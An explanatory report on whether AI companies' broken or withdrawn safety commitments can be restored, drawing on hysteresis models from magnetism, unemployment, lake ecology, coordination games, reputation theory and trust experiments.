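# Hysteresis in AI Governance: Can Broken Safety Commitments Be Rebuilt?

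## What is hysteresis, and how would it show in AI governance?

Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's state on its history, so that removing a cause does not undo its effect. The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word in 1881 to describe magnets, and economists later applied it to labour markets and ecologists to lakes. AI governance is the set of laws, company rules and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The hypothesis here is that if a company breaks or drops a safety promise under pressure, it may not restore the promise after the pressure has gone, and other companies, governments and the public may not regain their trust in that promise.

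### The companies and their promises

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their public safety promises are voluntary commitments, which no law compels them to make. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that the White House obtained eight such commitments in 2023 from 15 companies, which intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning a company's own rules for testing its most capable models and adding safeguards as the risks grow. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international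 governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below thresholds the company itself had set.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published safety framework. In most of these frameworks, the company names capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. The company tests its models and, if they are close to a threshold, has to strengthen its protection against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Eight of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting development. A pause commitment is a promise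 to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, after METR's count.

Other parties rely on these promises largely because they have little else. A lab that spends months on safety testing falls behind if its rivals skip theirs, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Governments have built on the promises directly. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) cites Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, as saying that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers was "built heavily upon" the 2023 commitments. California went further and made the frameworks a legal requirement in SB 53. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a frontier developer with more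 than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can generally weaken the framework openly without breaking the law.

The public has the least information. Rost points out that labs define what safety means, test themselves against their own definition, and interpret the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Even if labs restored every lost commitment, the rules would still be fairly weak.

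### From magnets to unemployment and lakes

When a piece of iron is in a magnetic field, small regions inside it line up with the field. Part of that alignment stays after the field is removed, so the iron is now a magnet. Getting rid of the magnetism takes heat or a field in the opposite direction. Two identical pieces of iron, with no field around either, can therefore be in different states solely because of their histories.

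*Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986) used the idea to explain why unemployment stayed high after a shock. British unemployment peaked at 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970. By the mid-1980s it was over 12 percent, and no forecaster expected it to return to the old level. Most theories of the time held that unemployment drifts back towards a "natural" rate after a shock. Blanchard and Summers proposed that the shock itself moves the natural rate. In their account, workers who have jobs, the insiders, bargain over wages with the aim of keeping those jobs. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession become outsiders and no longer have a say. When demand recovers, the remaining insiders bargain only for themselves, so the lost jobs do not come back.

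The same paper puts the idea in a form that one can measure. Suppose that unemployment each year carries over a fixed share, ρ, of the previous year's rate, plus whatever new shocks arrive:

u(t) = ρ · u(t−1) + shock(t)

If ρ is exactly 1, a shock never fades and the system shows hysteresis in the strict sense, but if ρ is below 1, the effect dies away, however slowly. About a century of data gave estimates of 0.93 for Britain and 0.90 for the United States. At 0.93, half of a shock remains after nine and a half years. Blanchard and Summers admitted using "hysteresis" loosely, to mean a very high but not necessarily total dependence on the past. They also doubted that one simple equation fitted the record. British unemployment jumped after 1920, stayed high for two decades and dropped only with the Second World War, which looks more like a switch between levels than a slow fade.

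Ecologists work with that second picture, in which a system has two stable states and flips from one to the other. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes what happens when nutrients build up in a shallow lake. The water stays clear for a long time, then abruptly turns murky. Before the change, underwater plants kept the water clear, and the clear water let the plants grow. Once the plants are gone, fish stir up the sediment while looking for food and eat the small animals that graze on algae, so the water stays murky. Cutting nutrients to their level just before the collapse is not enough to clear it. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They returned in the 1990s, when phosphorus was substantially lower than when they had disappeared.

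The lake's two switch points would have counterparts in AI governance. The collapse threshold is the level of pressure at which a company stops keeping an existing commitment, and the return threshold is the lower level to which pressure must fall before the commitment comes back unaided. Whether AI commitments have such a gap is an open question, and lakes themselves vary. Deeper lakes may respond smoothly, with no gap. Scheffer and colleagues report that temporarily removing most of the fish from some shallow lakes can restore clear water permanently, provided the nutrient level is not too high.

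### Slow recovery, path dependence and irreversibility

A system that recovers slowly still returns to its earlier state on its own, given enough time. American unemployment rose from 4.8 to 8.3 percent in the recession of 1973–1975, then fell to 5.8 percent by 1979, reversing about 70 percent of the rise. In France, by contrast, Blanchard and Summers found that unemployment had risen every year since 1973.

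Writers on trust often fail to make this distinction clearly. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), a formal model of trust and reputation between parties that both cooperate and compete, reports "hysteresis" after a severe violation. Yet in its median run, trust reached 111% of its earlier level after 35 periods of good behaviour. The violation may still have caused a permanent loss, since trust might have risen higher without it, but comparing trust with its own past level cannot show this. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) is more careful. It models people who rely on AI help until their capacity to adapt drops below a critical point. When the help ends, conditions again allow a high level of capacity, but people below the critical point keep declining. The paper calls this structural hysteresis, "not merely slow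 adjustment". Recovery requires either direct investment in people's abilities or a temporary change in conditions that lowers the critical point.

Path dependence is the broader idea that earlier events limit or shape later outcomes. The safety framework is an example. METR proposed the concept in 2023, Anthropic published the first one that September, the Seoul signatories adopted the format eight months later, and California then wrote it into law. If companies had started with a different instrument, the law might look different today. This is not a case of hysteresis, because there was no temporary cause whose effects remained after it ended.

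Irreversibility means that the old state does not return at all. In a cloud forest, the trees catch water from passing clouds. If people cut the trees, that supply stops, and the ground can become too dry for the forest to grow again, even after logging ends. Lake Veluwe, by contrast, recovered once conditions had improved by more than they had worsened.

The right response to a broken commitment depends on which of these cases applies. If recovery is only slow, waiting is reasonable. Under hysteresis, waiting achieves nothing, and recovery takes either stronger pressure than existed before the commitment broke or a short, strong intervention of the kind that works on lakes. If the loss is irreversible, it makes more sense to work on a replacement.

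### The text, the conduct and the belief

The state of a safety commitment is harder to measure than the clarity of a lake, because its written text, the safe conduct it promised and other parties' belief in it can each fail or recover without the others.

The text of a commitment changes fastest. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. A company can restore a deleted sentence as quickly as it removed it. It also matters whether a commitment is breached, withdrawn or left to expire. A breach is a failure to do what a commitment requires while it is in force. A withdrawal openly ends or weakens a commitment, whether or not its terms allow this. An example of expiry is the AI Elections Accord, which leading AI companies signed in 2024, promising to curb the risks of AI to elections.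 It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus notes that the 2025 Munich Security Conference saw no effort to replace it.

Conduct takes longer to build than a written commitment because it needs staff, tests and security, and either can exist without the other. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published the framework they promised. Conduct may have outlasted the text of the elections accord, since the companies could have kept looking for AI-generated fakes after it expired.

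A company cannot restore trust by its own decision, because trust is other people's willingness to rely on it when it could gain by letting them down. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) treats public trust in government uses of AI as a matter of perception, separate from the harm or fairness of the systems. In its model, high trust can be fragile and low trust stable, so a survey showing that people trust a company today is a poor guide to how a scandal would affect that trust. The model covers recovery from shocks under fixed conditions and explicitly excludes tipping from one regime to another, so it cannot show whether a loss of trust is permanent.

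A company might therefore restore its old wording within a month and rebuild its testing within a year, but its rivals and regulators might still not believe it. Anyone who claims that a commitment has recovered, or that it shows hysteresis, has to specify which of the three they mean.

### Four tests

Four questions separate hysteresis from the things that resemble it.

1. Does the commitment return once the original pressure eases? A prompt return counts against hysteresis. A commitment that stays away counts in favour only if the pressure really has eased, and that is often doubtful. Kraus traces the 2025 turn of democratic governments away from AI safety to the Trump administration, geopolitical competition, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI is profitable. A pledge that stays dead while all of that continues is responding to the present, and its history may have nothing to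 do with it.

2. Does its return need stronger conditions than those that once sustained it? This is what happened at Lake Veluwe. The equivalent in AI would be a company that used to keep a promise on its own word and now keeps it only under audit or legal penalty. One cannot take such a gap for granted. Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, built a model of tax evasion in which restoring the old enforcement budget can fail to restore compliance after a collapse. The effect appears only when tax revenue pays for measures that change people's incentives, such as fines or education. Policing that merely catches evaders and makes them pay again never produces it. There is also a confounding factor peculiar to AI. The models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, so a demand for stronger safeguards may reflect greater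 danger and owe nothing to an earlier breach.

3. Do others treat parties with equal present conduct differently because of their past? This is the case of the two pieces of iron on the table. If two labs publish the same framework and let in the same inspectors, and a government believes only the one that never broke a promise, then history is doing some work. It need not be a trap, however. Past conduct is evidence about future conduct, and a sensible observer would weigh it. The case for hysteresis becomes stronger if the unequal treatment continues after the lab with the bad record has given as much proof of good behaviour as anyone could ask for.

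4. Does the gap persist, or only close slowly? This calls for repeated measurements over years, and for a comparison with a similar party that never broke its word. A party's own earlier level of trust is the wrong yardstick, for the reason that the 111% figure illustrates.

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI safety commitments show hysteresis as magnets and lakes do, and the nearest work is theoretical. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a contract penalty courts will enforce when a firm breaks a promise to keep people able to overrule an AI system. In the model, if insurers withdraw cover for long enough, the courts' willingness to enforce penalties collapses and does not recover when cover returns. A withdrawal lasting a single period has no lasting effect. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model from legal sources rather than estimating it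 from data, and knows of no court that has yet recognised the legal interest on which the argument depends.

Real-world evidence has to meet a higher standard. Scheffer and colleagues warn that neither a large, sudden change nor a self-reinforcing mechanism proves that a system has two stable states. The strongest cases in ecology combine repeated shifts back and forth, studies of what holds each state in place, and models that connect the two. AI governance has hardly had time for one shift in each direction. The first safety framework dates from September 2023, so the record covers little more than three years, whereas Lake Veluwe took about two decades to recover. Even at the British unemployment figure of 0.93, where every shock eventually fades, four fifths of a shock would remain after three years. A commitment that was slowly recovering would therefore look much the same over this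 period as one that was permanently lost.

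## Why might commitments collapse easily and return with difficulty?

The record on AI safety commitments is short, but economists have described four mechanisms that could delay or prevent the return of a broken one. Labs may keep a promise only while their rivals do. Observers may draw strong conclusions from a single broken promise. Partners may punish a breach by refusing to cooperate. A lab that has let staff and tools go may have to pay for them again. All four make recovery harder, but some produce hysteresis only under particular conditions.

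### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Suppose that a pledge to run months of safety tests before each release costs a lab c in lost time and sales. Keeping it brings a benefit b whatever the rivals do, for instance because cautious customers prefer a careful supplier. A further benefit depends on x, the share of the other labs that keep the same pledge. If none of them do, the lab loses customers to rivals that release earlier, and if all of them do, it loses hardly any. With s as the strength of this peer effect, the lab keeps the pledge if

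b + s · x ≥ c

Let b be 2 and s be 4. When all the other labs keep the pledge, keeping it is worth 2 + 4 = 6, so the pledge survives until its cost passes 6, the collapse threshold. Once every lab has dropped it, a lab that went back alone would gain only 2, so the pledge returns unaided only when the cost falls below 2, the return threshold. If competition pushes the cost from 4 to 7 and then eases until it is 4 again, the pledge does not come back, although every lab was keeping it at that cost before.

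At a cost of 4, both states are stable, and the tipping point between them is x = 0.5, where 2 + 4x = 4. If more than half of the labs resume the pledge together, each will find it worth keeping, and the rest will have reason to follow. A joint move can therefore restore the pledge even if the cost doesn't fall, much as removing fish can clear a murky lake even if its nutrient level stays the same.

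This is true hysteresis, but it depends on the labs being fairly alike. Suppose there were instead many labs, with private benefits spread evenly from −1 to 5 and the same average of 2. (A lab with a negative b might have investors who read caution as weakness.) At a cost of 4, half the labs would keep the pledge, whatever happened earlier. The labs would drop out one by one as the cost rose from 3 to 5, and return in reverse order as it fell. When benefits are spread evenly, the gap between the thresholds disappears once the range of benefits is wider than s. It is unclear which version better describes the dozen or so companies with safety frameworks, because they differ a good deal in their customers and owners, and nobody has measured how strongly they respond to one another.

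*The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) found the gap in a laboratory experiment with 128 students in fixed groups of four. In each of 60 rounds, the students chose high or low effort, and the group got the benefit of high effort only if all four chose it. The cost of effort changed gradually from round to round. At the middle cost, each student earned $3 if everyone chose high effort and $0.75 if everyone chose low, but lost $1.50 by choosing high effort when someone else did not. Groups achieved high effort at this cost 85% of the time when the cost had risen to it, but only 13% of the time when the cost had fallen to it.

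Romero then moved the cost for each set of groups to the opposite extreme and back to the middle. After a period when effort cost more than it could return, the groups that had begun well achieved high effort 56% of the time at the middle cost, down from 85%. After a period of very cheap effort, the groups that had begun badly rose from 13% to 69%. The loss was much smaller than in the simple model, where no group would have recovered at the middle cost. Having cooperated once seems to make it easier to cooperate again. The students were also slow to give up as the cost rose. When high effort could earn at most 6 cents, against a guaranteed 2 cents for low effort, 66% of them still chose high effort and risked losing $4.44.

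In Romero's theory, hysteresis also requires players to respond sharply enough to payoffs, because if their choices are close to random there is only one stable state. The critical sharpness is (N/(N−1))^N divided by the difference between high and low effort, where N is the size of the group. For the efforts in the experiment, this is 0.89 for a pair and 0.70 for a group of four, so larger groups are more prone to hysteresis. This holds for a game in which one player's low effort spoils the result for everybody, which is harsher than most competition between AI labs.

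Romero cites two experiments that bear on how a group can escape low effort. Weber (2006) found that groups which started small and grew to twelve people could coordinate on high effort, while groups which started with twelve never did. Brandts and Cooper (2006) paid temporary bonuses for high effort, and effort stayed above its old level after the bonuses ended. The first result favours restarting a pledge among a few labs, and the second favours a temporary government subsidy for the pledge.

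People can also overestimate the effect of history. In coordination games, low effort is the safe choice, so groups that get stuck at low effort may simply contain more cautious people. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli removed this problem by assigning precedents at random. He found that precedent still mattered, but less than comparisons of naturally occurring precedents had suggested. AI labs' broken commitments are not randomly assigned, so a lab that has dropped a pledge and not resumed it may never have valued the pledge much. In that case, its record provides very little evidence of hysteresis.

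Governments may face the same coordination problem. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) argues that insecurity makes states unwilling to accept binding commitments. The resulting agreements are weak and undermine the credibility of the whole regime, which then cannot reassure anyone, so the insecurity persists. Reddy sees this decline in the AI summits from Bletchley to Delhi. The loop is plausible, but Reddy supports it with a causal diagram and no data. Rivalry between states, one of the causes in the loop, has also not gone away, so the loop is not yet evidence of hysteresis.

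### What one broken promise tells an observer

Regulators and rivals have to judge from outside whether a lab means what it promises. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a lab is committed, meaning that it tries to keep its word even when doing so hurts its interests, and a 30% chance that it is an opportunist. Suppose also that committed labs keep hard promises, such as delaying a profitable release, 90% of the time, while opportunists keep them 30% of the time. For easy promises, such as publishing a policy document, the rates are 99% and 95%.

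Bayes' rule gives the belief that the observer should hold after each event. It is simplest in odds, the probability that the lab is committed divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (how often committed labs do this ÷ how often opportunists do it)

The odds that the lab is committed rather than opportunistic start at 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Committed labs break a hard promise 10% of the time and opportunists 70%, so if the lab breaks one, the observer divides the odds by 7. The odds fall to one third, a probability of 0.25.

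Each hard promise that the lab then keeps multiplies the odds by 3. One brings the probability back to 0.50, and a second takes it to 0.75, slightly above where it began. An easy promise multiplies the odds by only 1.04, because opportunists keep nearly all of those too. It takes 48 easy promises to get back to 0.70. A lab that drops a hard promise and then publishes reports on schedule therefore gives observers very little reason to change their minds.

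Trust in this example falls quickly and rises more slowly, but this is not hysteresis because the order of the evidence makes no difference. A lab ends at 0.75 whether it keeps two hard promises and then breaks one, or breaks one and then keeps two. The observer's belief depends only on the whole record, and enough good conduct always repairs it. The asymmetry can also reverse. If a promise were so demanding that committed labs kept it only half the time and opportunists 5% of the time, breaking it would lower the probability only from 0.70 to 0.55, and keeping the next one would raise it to 0.92. Laboratory trust games can test how real people depart from Bayes' rule after a betrayal.

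However, beliefs like these can shift labs from one state of the coordination problem to the other. A lab that gives each rival a 0.70 chance of being committed expects that rival to keep a hard promise with probability 0.72. In the model with b = 2 and s = 4, keeping its own pledge is worth 2 + 4 × 0.72 = 4.88, which exceeds a cost of 4. If a scandal lowers the lab's belief about every rival to 0.25, the share it expects to keep their promises falls to 0.45 and the value of its own pledge falls to 3.8. The lab then gives up its pledge even though its own costs have not changed. *Learning and Hysteresis in a Dynamic Coordination Game* describes a related effect, in which players with incomplete information learn to adjust their beliefs in ways that justify the status quo, so whichever state they are in lasts longer than conditions alone would warrant.

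### When distrust cuts off the evidence

Keeping two hard promises repairs the damage only if the lab has the chance to make them and the observer sees what happens. If the observer deals only with labs it considers more likely committed than not, the order of events matters a great deal. When a lab keeps two hard promises first, the observer's belief that it is committed rises to 0.95, so a later breach lowers it only to 0.75 and the dealings continue. If the lab begins with the breach, the belief falls to 0.25 and the dealings end, so the observer gets no new evidence and the belief stays there. On the assumed rates, one committed lab in ten would break its first hard promise and be shut out.

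Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the hot stove effect, in which learners who repeat what has worked and avoid what has not become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Trying an overrated option again corrects the mistake, but learners don't retry the options they underrate. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces this bias but also makes learners stick for longer with options that really are bad. A regulator who gives every lab a second chance would face the same trade-off, because some labs would not deserve one.

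Distrust sometimes reduces contact without ending it, a case Denrell (2024) analyzes in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose a learner takes two samples from a source whose true average is zero, then ten more if the first two look good but only one more if they look bad. A first impression of +1 shrinks on average to +1/6, while one of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 because fewer new samples dilute it. With a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below the truth. Using Bayes' rule removes the average bias, but most learners still end up with too low an estimate.

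The bias disappears in the long run if sampling continues. An observer who reduces contact with a lab after a breach will therefore probably judge it unfairly for some time but eventually correct the error. This is slow recovery. Hysteresis occurs only if the observer ends contact completely. A government that cancels its meetings with a lab may still learn about it from journalists, customers and independent testers, and its opinion of the lab can then recover without renewed dealings.

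So far the distrusted lab has gone on behaving well, and the observer has been wrong about it. Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, describes a case where the distrust becomes correct, because it takes away the reason to behave well. In each period a firm decides whether to make a costly effort, and a partner decides whether to do business with it before seeing what it chose. If the two do business, everyone learns whether the firm made the effort. If they do not, this becomes known only with probability π. Some firms always make the effort and some never do, but ordinary firms do so when it pays. Let δ be the chance that the firm survives into the next period, and measure the cost of effort as a share of what the partner's business is worth. Provided that firms rarely change from one type to another, the trap exists when

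δπ / (1 − δ + δπ) < cost < δ

With δ at 0.9 and π at 0.1, the condition covers costs between 0.47 and 0.9. An ordinary firm with a good reputation works to keep it, because partners would notice any lapse at once. The same firm with a bad reputation does not try to improve it, because it would bear the cost of effort in every period with only a one in ten chance each time that anyone found out. Two firms with identical costs and prospects can therefore stay in these opposite positions for a very long time because of something that happened long ago. In earlier models, such a trap was one of several possible outcomes. Levine shows that over a range of costs, including 0.6 in this example, it is the only one.

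The trap depends heavily on π. If π rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the lower limit moves from 0.47 to 0.82, and a firm with a cost of 0.6 makes the effort whatever its reputation. Levine also finds that the trap disappears if partners can see the effort before deciding whether to deal with the firm, or if the firm can see that a partner has committed before deciding whether to make the effort.

Other models of reputation, which Levine reviews, predict nearly the opposite. In Liu (2011), for example, firms with a good reputation exploit it until it wears away, then work to rebuild it, so no firm stays trapped with a bad one. The outcome depends largely on what outsiders can see, which for AI labs varies from pledge to pledge. Anyone with an account can test whether a released model refuses to help with a weapon, so even a lab that nobody trusts can prove itself there. But how well a lab guards its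 model weights, or how carefully it tests systems that it uses only internally, is visible mainly to people it lets in. If Levine's mechanism operates in AI governance at all, it is more likely to affect pledges like these, which outsiders cannot easily check.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models AI users and developers, and defines trust as checking less often. Developers produce either safe systems at an extra cost or unsafe ones at the risk of a penalty. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or respond to what the developer did last time. They can also follow a trust rule, where they keep adopting after several safe rounds in a row and check only occasionally, or a distrust rule, where they stop adopting after several unsafe rounds and check only occasionally. Successful strategies spread as users and developers imitate their peers.

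In one stable outcome of this model, developers build unsafe systems and nobody uses them. This outcome is stable whenever unsafe AI does users more harm than good. In another, developers build safe systems and everyone uses them, which is stable whenever the penalty for unsafe systems exceeds the extra cost of safety. Both conditions can hold at once, in which case the outcome depends on history. A developer without users would pay for safety and earn nothing from it. The penalty does not change this, because in the model it falls only on unsafe systems that people use. Sanctions strong enough to keep a trusted industry safe could therefore fail to revive one that its users have left.

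In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, developers' safety depended heavily on the cost of checking. The penalty was too small to deter anyone by itself, and a safe system gave users a benefit of 4. Developers stayed safe when the checking cost was low. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at 1, adoption collapsed and developers stayed unsafe. When simulated users and developers learned from their own experience, the collapse came only at a cost of about 2. Even then, 56% of developers behaved safely if these learners picked an option at random 10% of the time instead of 1%. The added exploration left more users who still checked, much as the hot stove effect weakens when people occasionally retry something they have written off. Each simulation held the cost of checking fixed, so none tested for hysteresis by raising the cost and then lowering it again.

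### Punishment and forgiveness

A breach can also end cooperation because the other side wants to punish it. Suppose two labs agree to hold back each release until they have finished testing. Each earns 3 per round while both comply and 1 per round while neither does. A lab that breaks the agreement while the other complies earns 5 in that round. A lab that cheats therefore gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round of punishment. The weight of those later losses depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit that arrives next round.

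If the partner never cooperates again, cheating does not pay as long as

δ + δ² + δ³ + … ≥ 1

which holds from δ = 0.5 upwards. If the partner punishes for three rounds and then goes back to cooperating, only the first three terms count, and the requirement rises to about 0.54. Two rounds of punishment need 0.62, and a single round is never quite enough. A partner who forgives after three rounds thus deters cheating almost as well as one who never forgives, and theory does not require unforgiving partners. Three rounds of punishment followed by a return to normal is a delay, with no hysteresis in it.

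Permanent punishment also works poorly when labs make mistakes. If each lab fails to do what it intended one time in eight, two labs that both mean to comply would see a violation after a little over four rounds on average, and neither would ever cooperate again. The punisher and the cheat also both give up 2 in every round of punishment, so the punisher always has a reason to make peace.

Even so, cooperation is not guaranteed to return. At any discount factor, the best response to a partner who refuses to cooperate is to refuse as well, so mutual refusal is always a stable outcome. Suppose a race makes both labs impatient, δ falls to 0.4 and the agreement breaks down. When δ rises back to 0.6, cooperation is possible again, but the labs still have to move to it together. The labs in the coordination model face the same problem, and here too hysteresis is only one possible result.

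Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated game of this type in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, in most versions one time in eight. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players still cooperated 63–77% of the time right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without reversals. After cooperation broke down, they returned to it in 18–33% of the rounds that followed, compared with 6–28% without reversals.

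Players who used the common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before responding. Some then punished once or twice and tried cooperating again, while others never cooperated with that partner again. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever the payoffs allowed cooperation to last, yet a substantial number of players defected throughout. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

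The evidence for leniency, meaning that players wait before punishing, is considerably stronger than the evidence for forgiveness afterwards. The two ranges for a return to cooperation overlap, and even in the noisy games players stayed uncooperative in at least two thirds of the rounds right after a breakdown. Leniency also made sense in these games because a defection might have been an accident. Other labs could give the same benefit of the doubt to a lab that publishes a required report three weeks late, but not to one that announces it is dropping its pause commitment, because the announcement is clearly deliberate. They may still forgive that lab for other reasons.

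### The cost of building it again

A lab may have to pay again for people and equipment to resume the conduct that a pledge requires. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) studied firms that must pay once to enter a market and once to leave it, while the price of their product moves unpredictably. Such a firm enters only when the price exceeds its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leaves only when the price falls below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the prices that trigger entry and exit, the firm remains where it already is, whether in or out of the market.

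A safety team fits this pattern. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year to run, $20 million to recruit and equip, and $5 million to close down, and the interest rate is 10%. Because of interest alone, a lab will start a team only if it is worth more than $12 million a year, and will close an existing one only if its value falls below $9.5 million. If that value drops from $11 million to $9 million during a price war and then recovers to $11 million, a lab that closed its team will not reopen it, while a lab that kept its team will continue to run it.

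Uncertainty widens the gap by giving a lab reason to wait before either rebuilding or closing. If it rebuilds and conditions turn bad again, it wastes $20 million, and if it closes and they improve, it has to rebuild. Dixit's calculations gave significant hysteresis even when the sunk costs were small, so the cost of a safety team could matter even if it is trivial next to an AI company's spending on computing power. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the result to a broad class of assumptions about how conditions change over time, and finds that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow. The gap is therefore probably wide for a promise that needs a secure data centre or a specialist testing group, and narrow for a promise to publish a summary.

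Much of the sunk cost of a safety team is in its members' knowledge. People who leave take their understanding of how the tests work and which results to distrust, and some join competitors. The tools they leave behind go out of date as the models change, so rebuilding probably becomes more expensive the longer a lab waits. Applicants may also want higher pay or firmer guarantees before joining a group that the company has disbanded before.

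This is true hysteresis, since the lab needs better conditions to rebuild a team than it needed to keep one. But it is easier to reverse than a reputation trap or a coordination failure, because one lab can end it by spending the money, without anyone else having to believe in it or act at the same time. Sunk costs also give firms a reason to keep what they have already built. Dixit has used this reasoning to explain why Japanese firms that entered the American market under a favourable exchange rate might stay after the advantage had gone. Similarly, a company that built up its testing because governments were pressing for it in 2023 has some incentive to keep the staff now that the pressure has eased.

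Rebuilding costs also make the coordination problem worse. Suppose the labs in the earlier example, which have all abandoned a pledge with b = 2, s = 4 and a cost of 4, have also dismissed their testers, so that returning costs each lab an extra 1 per year in interest on the new investment. A lab now resumes the pledge only if 2 + 4x is at least 5. A joint move has to include more than three quarters of the other labs, where half was enough before, and the pledge returns without a joint move only if its ordinary cost falls below 1. Labs that drop a pledge but keep the people who carried it out avoid this extra cost.

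## What do experiments show about trust after a broken promise?

A lab that has dropped a safety pledge cannot buy back the trust of regulators, rivals or the public the way it can pay to rebuild its testing team. Psychologists and management researchers have studied what restores trust, mostly by having students play games for small sums or judge a company they have read about. None of these experiments involved an AI lab, but they help distinguish breaches that people soon get over from those that do lasting damage.

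### Selfish conduct and false promises

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, gave 262 participants $6 in each of seven rounds. Participants could keep the money or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, it tripled to $18, and the partner chose how much to give back. The researchers had scripted these choices so that the partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants learned the partner's choice after each round, even if they had kept their money.

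Half of the participants also received false promises. Before round 1, the partner wrote that it would return $12, and before round 2 it wrote that this time it really would. For the other half, the partner was just as selfish but made no promises in those rounds. Before round 3, when the good behaviour began, some participants in each half received a written promise that the partner would return $9 every round. Others received an apology, both messages or neither.

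Among participants who got neither message, those whose partner had never lied soon started to pass their money again. In round 6, those who had been deceived passed their money 36 percentage points less often, although both groups had seen the same two bad rounds and the same three good ones. The table shows how many percentage points deception and a new promise added to or subtracted from the share of participants who passed their money, as estimated from Schweitzer and colleagues' model.

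| Round | Earlier deception, no new message | New promise, no earlier deception | New promise after deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |
| Long run (projected) | −37 | 0 | +8 |

If the partner had not lied before, a new promise immediately restored a great deal of trust. Its advantage over no promise then faded, because participants who had received no promise could see that the partner had changed. If the partner had lied, the same promise had very little effect. The apology had no significant effect in either case.

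People here responded differently to equal present conduct because of the past, which is one of the signs of hysteresis. Their caution was reasonable, since a partner who lies twice has shown more bad intent than one who is merely selfish. It is less certain that their trust would have stayed lower for good. Schweitzer and colleagues assumed that trust recovers along a curve, on a scale that they then converted to probabilities:

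trust in round r = A − B · e^(−δ(r − 3))

A is the level at which trust eventually settles, B is how far below that level it stands in round 3, and δ is the speed of recovery. The fitted values of A correspond to passing the money about 89% of the time without deception and 52% with it. But the recovery part of the curve is based on only four rounds, too few to distinguish a lower final level from a slower recovery. The long-run gap has a standard error of 17 points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 70 points. The paper's conclusion that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers" is therefore a projection.

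The experiment also made recovery easier than it often is in real life, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge. Participants saw their partner's good behaviour even when they refused to deal with that partner, whereas a government that cuts off a lab may see little of what the lab does afterwards. Because every partner began badly, the results do not show whether trust recovered completely, even among participants who were not deceived.

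A safety pledge that a lab withdraws openly falls between the two conditions. The lab did make a promise, which the merely selfish partner did not. But unlike the deceptive partner, it may have meant the promise at the time, and it announced the change instead of saying one thing and doing another. If the experiment is a guide, the damage to trust depends heavily on whether observers think the lab lied or changed its mind, so the dispute over whether Anthropic misled its audience has practical consequences.

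### Incompetence and bad faith

People also judge a breach of trust by what they think caused it. A breach they attribute to dishonesty or bad faith is called an integrity violation, and one they attribute to a lack of skill or knowledge is called a competence violation. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior job in tax accounting. The interviewer had heard from the applicant's previous employer that she had filed a return understating a client's income. In one version, she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in the other, of doing it on purpose. The applicant either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

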